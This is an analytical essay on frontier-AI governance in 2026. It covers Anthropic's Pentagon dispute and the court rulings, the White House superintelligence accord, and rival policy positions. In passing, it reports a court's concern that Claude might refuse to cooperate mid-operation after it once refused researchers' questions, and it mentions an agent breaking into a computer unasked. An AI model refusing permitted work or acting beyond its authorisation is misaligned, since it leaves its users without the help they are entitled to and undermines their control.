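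The record so far partly supports each side. Within a few months, Anthropic's evidence about Mythos Preview helped change the Trump administration's mind about testing. But the resulting order is voluntary and doesn't require any developer to stop anything.

Critics also suspect that "government should decide" has become an excuse for companies not to restrain themselves. Anthropic writes on its policy page that a technology moving so fast "should not be governed by the industry alone", and that companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe. Both statements are sensible, and only a government can bind every company, but a company can still restrain itself before there is a law. The need for a law doesn't settle whether a company should release a particular model this month. A company can also sound responsible by calling for a law it doesn't expect to pass,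 while giving up very little.

Asking a company for a conditional promise would test its sincerity. Anthropic, for example, could promise to pause if certain named rivals did the same, provided its lawyers could reconcile the promise with competition law. It would lose nothing if the rivals refused, and if they agreed, it could no longer say that it would be holding back alone. Its spending on candidates who favour stricter oversight suggests that it isn't only looking for an excuse not to pause. But its October draft bill was weaker than its own June framework, which suggests that it is less keen on being stopped.

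### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic held back alone in its dispute with the Pentagon, and suffered for it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a person making the decision. These restrictions caused no difficulty at first. The Pentagon granted the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

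That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei defended them mainly on grounds of expertise, telling Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

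A manufacturer is well placed to say that its product isn't reliable enough for a weapon. Whether surveillance law protects Americans adequately is a political question, and Anthropic has no more authority on it than anyone else. Anthropic may have noticed the gap in the law before Congress did, but that would be a reason to tell Congress about it rather than decide the question itself.

The government based its case on legitimacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He later wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A military commander would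 understandably dislike that arrangement.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the point more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on, because they then can't be sure it will work when they need it.

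Amodei agreed publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also had less control than the word "veto" implies. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what officials ask it, so its limits on use existed only as contract terms. Refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is different from cancelling a military operation. The difference would shrink if only one company could supply what the military needed, or if every capable company refused. But by Hegseth's own account there were plenty of other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

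The legitimacy argument therefore supports the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, but it does much less to justify the government's actions against Anthropic. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The company can hardly have been both a threat to national security and essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

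### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
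| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the other statute, by two votes to one |

When the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's emergency request in April, it weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order.

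In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

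Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court was interpreting the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers risks from "any person". On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because it had once refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency. Lin had considered what seems to be the same incident and gave it little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy was not a reason.

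Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought the 2018 act, like the statute in California, requires malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the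 Pentagon can order its own contractors to remove Anthropic's products. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a single government win was enough to create risks for everyone involved.

The two courts decided how far two procurement statutes let the government go against a supplier that sets its own limits on AI in war, not who should set those limits. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still affect what other developers are willing to tell officials. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, urged the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A developer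 that knows its model is too unreliable for a weapon now has a financial reason to keep quiet about it, when a government that depends on developers' knowledge should want them to share it.

### The White House accord

While the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, the White House invited Amodei to sign a safety agreement. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document is two pages long, including the signatures.

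Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in words that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
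2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

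Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audit and review. Critics usually underrate the accord. It didn't have to wait for Congress, and since the main American competitors all signed, none has to adopt the controls alone. If the controls work, legislators can later copy them into law, as California's did with safety frameworks.

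But the accord creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Under the four layers, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, with no provision for sending them to the government, the public or the other signatories. A company therefore can't easily tell whether its rivals are complying, and may start to cut corners because it suspects them of doing so. Each company still decides how dangerous a model is allowed to be, so the conflict of interest remains.

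The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI fit the third layer, but both companies had promised them before the accord existed, so the companies would probably have brought them in without it. In October, Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force stressed that the government must now make sure the commitments lead to action, MeriTalk reports, but his task force's recommendations aren't due until February 2027.

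### Governance by phone call

The administration has often dealt with AI companies through personal contact and individual deals. In May 2026, after a call from David Sacks, Trump put off his testing order about three hours before the ceremony. Some of the executives he had invited were already flying to Washington. One official said Sacks had made the call "unbeknownst to anybody".

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, took this as evidence that the United States had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, and that policy depended on whom the president had spoken to last. They were writing about calls to the president, but their criticism applies equally to pressure from his officials on companies. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who described the alternative to a settled procedure as "opaque and essentially lawless",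 with officials getting access to models through back channels on terms they set case by case.

Rozenshtein isn't neutral in the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. He filed a brief on the company's side in the D.C. Circuit in March, and Lawfare, the legal publication that carried the article, has since listed him as a member of its technical staff. But others with no such connection have said much the same. After the June suspension of Anthropic's models, Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complained of "vibe policymaking", a series of deals with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process.

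Informal pressure does have advantages. Officials can apply it within hours, whereas Congress has spent years without passing a law. Companies also often give way. OpenAI staggered a release at the White House's request, and Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models so that the suspension would end. An official who thinks an attack is coming will reasonably use whatever means he has.

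The drawback is that a company can't appeal against a phone call. It also can't tell whether a competitor received the same call, or whether the next official will honour what this one agreed. Informality benefits the company with the best contacts, since a friend of the industry can simply telephone the president.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without an orderly process, a frightened White House would eventually overreach. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models 17 days later. The suspension was certainly not orderly, but whether it was an overreach depends partly on evidence the government never published. Trump had signed the order after all by then, but its voluntary process didn't prevent the suspension. This supports the article's conclusion that stability will have to come from Congress.

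### Four positions

President Trump thinks companies should mostly govern themselves under general law. Anthropic says companies should supply information and the state should make binding rules. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants democratic governments to preserve their ability to make good decisions about AI, which would mean relying less on what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute has asked companies to stop until governments and scientists catch up. The table shows what each position seems to imply for the three cases, though those who hold it haven't necessarily said so.

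| Position | Dropping the promise to pause | Limits on military use | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies govern themselves (Trump) | A matter for the company | The government decides, as the customer | Enough for now |
| Companies inform, the state binds (Anthropic) | Acceptable, because one company can't usefully pause alone | A supplier may refuse uses it thinks unsafe | A start, but no substitute for law |
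| The state builds its own knowledge (LawAI) | Less important if officials can judge the danger themselves | The military tests reliability itself | Too dependent on auditors the companies choose |
| Companies stop until there is law (Future of Life Institute) | Wrong | A smaller question than whether to build the model | Far too little |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the president's terms for the companies at the signing of the accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". General law is supposed to deal with whatever goes wrong. Trump's June order told the attorney general to prioritise using existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Those laws work quite well against a hacker with a chatbot, but much less well against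 a developer whose agent breaks into a computer without being asked, because computer crimes generally require somebody to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Trump has also made large exceptions to self-policing by punishing one company for setting its own limits and allowing his officials to take its models off the market.

Anthropic's position assigns developers and governments the work each does best and gives weight to the legitimacy argument. Its weakness is that it assumes a functioning legislature, so it offers little guidance on what a developer should do when it has informed everyone and the state has still imposed no binding rules.

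LawAI calls its strategy "radical optionality". It argues that some policies would make AI meaningfully safer without hindering innovation much, and that governments should adopt these aggressively without waiting to settle the larger argument about regulation. Expanding the government's own testing staff seems a good candidate. Bailey's complaint that the United States has no reliable way to measure frontier risk, and no institution built to do so, also supports this. A larger staff would weaken the expertise argument over time, since officials who can test a model properly have less need to defer to its developer. But building that staff would take years, and the government would still need the developer's cooperation or a law to test the newest models.

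The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they wouldn't. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. People who hold this view think that a company has no right to expose everyone else to a model it can't show is safe. On that premise, the argument from competition fails, because a competitor's willingness to do the same doesn't justify it.

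The practical objection is that the companies most willing to stop would probably be the most careful ones. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Supporters of a pause can reply that this shows why governments have to enforce one, but then they, like Anthropic, need a legislature to act. They disagree with Anthropic about what a company should do until then.
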